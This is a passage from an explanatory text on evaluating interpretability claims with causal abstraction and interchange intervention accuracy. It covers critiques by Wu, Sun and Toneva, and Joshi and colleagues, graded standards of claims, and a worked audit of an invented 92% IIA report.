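A stand-in is most valuable for untested cases, and an average over tested cases is weak evidence about them. The choice of algorithm matters too. Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for directions that replace one fact with another, such as the Eiffel Tower's location with another landmark's. They learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In the same reply, Wu and colleagues object that the matching algorithm is "return the source's answer", which fits any model that returns an answer. A perfect score would justify full confidence in this stand-in, but the stand-in would be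 useless. Wu and colleagues recommend learning directions from many examples and testing them on others, because success on new facts would be evidence for a more interesting algorithm.

### Doubts about partial explanations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the framework itself makes imperfect explanations hard to reason about. Under the framework, one model either is or is not an abstraction of another, but explanations vary in quality, and some cover only part of what a network does.

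The exact definition of causal abstraction gives no meaning to a score of 92%, but Sun and Toneva acknowledge that Beckers and others have softened it by adding distances. Sun and Toneva object to the softened versions on practical grounds. A meaningful distance between states made of discrete symbols is hard to define, and comparing two networks requires a full interpretation of each. IIA avoids the first problem by counting every mismatch as one failure, but this means a near miss in an addition task counts the same as an answer that is far off.

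Their own method tests whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it:

1. Alter parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The resulting variants should still run the same algorithm as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a variant is closer to its own original than the other network is.

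The score is near 0 if the variants are always closer to their originals than the other network is, and near 1 if they are no closer. Sun and Toneva tried it on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

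The method can therefore detect degrees of similarity, but it doesn't replace IIA. Two networks could share an algorithm nobody has thought of, and Sun and Toneva accept that their score cannot identify it. Their definition also lets an interpretation's outputs differ from the network's by up to a chosen amount η, so they too need a graded standard. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust a percentage reported alone, but it doesn't show that the percentage is meaningless.

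### Matching the claim to the causal evidence

The first reading describes what the researcher measured, and the stronger readings need further evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. They use a classification by the causal inference researcher Judea Pearl. The table shows this classification applied to the site for Y1.

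| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Association | Activations at the site differ between equal and unequal first pairs |
| Intervention | Swaps at the site have the predicted result in 92% of tests |
| Counterfactual | On this input, the network would have answered True if Y1 had been False |

Evidence for one kind of claim does not in general support a claim further down the table. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the methods justified. For example, researchers replaced some activations, saw the behaviour change, and wrote that a component "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit". Few papers define the quantity they estimate, so Joshi and colleagues had to classify claims by their verbs. Their result therefore describes how readers could understand the claims, which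 may differ from what the researchers meant.

IIA is evidence about interventions, averaged over many pairs of inputs. Counterfactuals about a particular pair are easier to establish for a neural network than for a patient in a drug trial, because anyone can run the same base input again with the swap and see what happens. The counterfactual is known for any pair tested this way and remains a prediction for the rest.

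Joshi and colleagues' warning about the "the" in "the mechanism" is harder to answer. If replacing some activations changes the behaviour as predicted, those activations are sufficient for the change. Calling them "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour depends on them and that no other part of the network could produce it.

In the shortcut network, suppose we copy only neuron P, which detects two pentagons, and leave neuron E, the site for Y1, unchanged. If the source begins with two pentagons and the base with an unequal pair, P turns on while E stays off, and the later layers compute the output as if the first pair were equal. This happens for 9 × 54 = 486 of the 6,561 pairs of inputs. So E carries Y1, but the later layers also receive information about the first pair from P.

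### When an abstraction explains

Even an algorithm that passes every test may explain little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) distinguishes whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so is a good explanation.

For the first question, they propose a minimal standard. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after the researcher redescribes the network's variables using some allowed class of translations. They are inclined to accept this standard even if any translation is allowed, because the match still shows how to control the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm for the task qualifies in that case.

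One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores two values. D1 records whether the first pair is equal, and D2 is the correct answer, which the circuit copies to its output. No variable records whether the second pair is equal, but we can infer this because it is true exactly when D1 and D2 have the same value. We can therefore redescribe the circuit as having Y1 and Y2, which record whether the first and second pairs are equal.

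Swapping D1 alone never changes the output, so its IIA for Y1 is the no-effect baseline of 55.6%. If we also recalculate D2 after each swap to keep the implied value of Y2 the same, the IIA is 100%. The circuit meets the minimal standard for implementing the algorithm, but many people would hesitate to attribute its success to representing whether the second pair is equal.

Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to what we want from explanations. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than only explain its behavior on a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a child can solve hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she uses the algorithm with Y1 and Y2, she should also succeed with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the original problems did not test the ability we had in mind.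 Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that locating causal variables in language models helps predict how the models will do on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

Geiger and colleagues imagine a case relevant to imperfect scores, in which a network treats one unequal pair as equal and so gives a wrong answer. Strictly speaking, the network implements a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair, but it may be more illuminating to say that it runs the simple algorithm and misrepresents the pair. They suggest two possible reasons. Simpler algorithms may predict more, and a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it.

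The two-squares network presents the same choice between the original rule for Y1 and the revised one, "equal and not both squares". The revised rule is better for predicting what the network does now, but the original might be better for predicting how more training would change it, because training pushes the network towards correct answers.

### Four grades of claim

The table ranks claims by strength. Each needs the evidence in its own row and in the rows above it.

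| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The algorithm predicts these interventions at this rate | A stated sampling rule and alignment, fresh tests and a confidence interval |
| This site carries this variable | High agreement where the output should change, a restricted class of maps, low scores for untrained networks and rival algorithms, and success on new kinds of input |
| The network relies on this site for the variable | Copying the rest of the layer does not transfer the variable, and swaps do not work through hidden pathways |
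| The network runs this algorithm | Success for every variable, alone and in combination, correct intermediate values, and no separate influence from unmapped components |

The second grade is clearer with a definition of "carries". In their paper on explanation, Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must contain the information, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. Recorded activations can establish the first condition. An interchange intervention tests the other two together, because it can put "unequal" into a run whose first pair is equal. If the answer then matches the inserted value instead of the input, the network is using a false value.

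Claims about which site carries a variable also need care, because a component that scores zero by itself may still play a part, and the most important components may not carry the variable on their own. When Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 for the order of the names, the IIA was about 11% just before one attention block, 48% at the block's output and 69% after the model had added that output to the residual stream. This is good evidence that the block supplies much of the information. Yet each of the block's attention heads scored 0% by itself. Removing either of two particular heads from the site lowered the score more than removing any other head, but those two together scored less than 20%.

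A score below 100% rules out the fourth claim in its unqualified form. The researcher can still make a qualified claim if she can describe the exceptions and confirm them on held-out tests. For example, "The network compares the two pairs, but treats two squares as unequal" is much more informative than an IIA of 88.9%.

A higher score does not necessarily justify a higher grade. The network with spare copies of its sites has an IIA of 100% for each variable alone, but it usually fails when both change at once, so it does not run the algorithm. The two-squares network has a lower score but comes much closer to the fourth grade once we state its exception.

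### Auditing a report

In an invented report, a researcher studies a network trained on hierarchical equality with a large set of objects. She chooses a site for Y1 using separate data, then runs 2,000 independent tests and gets an IIA of 92%. The swap should change the output in 40% of the tests, and agreement on the other 60% is 99%. She concludes that the network solves the task by comparing the two pairs.

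We can begin by recovering the number that she left out. If x is the agreement where the output should change, then

0.40x + 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.92

so x is 81.5%. The table gives the counts, with 95% intervals from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Tests | Number | Matches | IIA | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output should change | 800 | 652 | 81.5% | 76.7% to 86.3% |
| Output should not change | 1,200 | 1,188 | 99.0% | 95.1% to 100% |
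| All | 2,000 | 1,840 | 92.0% | 89.0% to 95.0% |

If the network makes no mistakes, a site with no effect would score 60%, so this site must affect the output. It doesn't just flip every answer, because it would then have failed the 1,200 tests in which the output should stay the same. It could still carry more than Y1. A site that carried the whole input would also pass those 1,200 tests if the source and base always had the same answer in them, so we need to know how often the two answers differed. We also need the network's ordinary accuracy to check the 60% baseline.

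The overall interval has a half-width of about 3 points, which is correct for one site and a fixed number of tests. If she had chosen the best of 20 sites using these same tests, a Bonferroni correction would increase it to 4.1 points. The more serious uncertainty is where the 160 failures lie. They could all be in one tenth of the tests, which would then fail 80% of the time. The interval also allows an overall failure rate of 11%, in which case a group of that size could fail every time.

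The results support this sentence:

- "At this site, the algorithm predicted the network's answer in 92% of 2,000 independent swaps of Y1 (95% interval: 89% to 95%), including 81.5% of the 800 swaps that should have changed it."

They do not support these two:

- "The network runs the algorithm on 92% of inputs."
- "Changing Y1 at this site will produce the predicted new answer at least nine times in ten."

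The first unsupported sentence confuses tests with inputs. Each test pairs a base with a source, so a network can pass most tests even if there is no input on which it always follows the algorithm. In the two-squares network, for example, every base fails with some of the sources. The data contradict the other sentence, which concerns only swaps that should change the answer. The upper end of the interval for those swaps is 86.3%.

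Her conclusion that the network compares the two pairs is a claim of the fourth grade, but she hasn't tested Y2, done joint swaps or checked the unmapped components. Even a claim of the second grade would require controls that she doesn't report, such as running the same search on an untrained network.

To support a stronger claim, she could start by examining the 148 failures among the swaps that should have changed the answer. If nearly all of them had sources with the same kind of first pair, she could describe the exception and test it on new pairs. She might then be able to say much more about the network, although the original algorithm's IIA would still be 92%.
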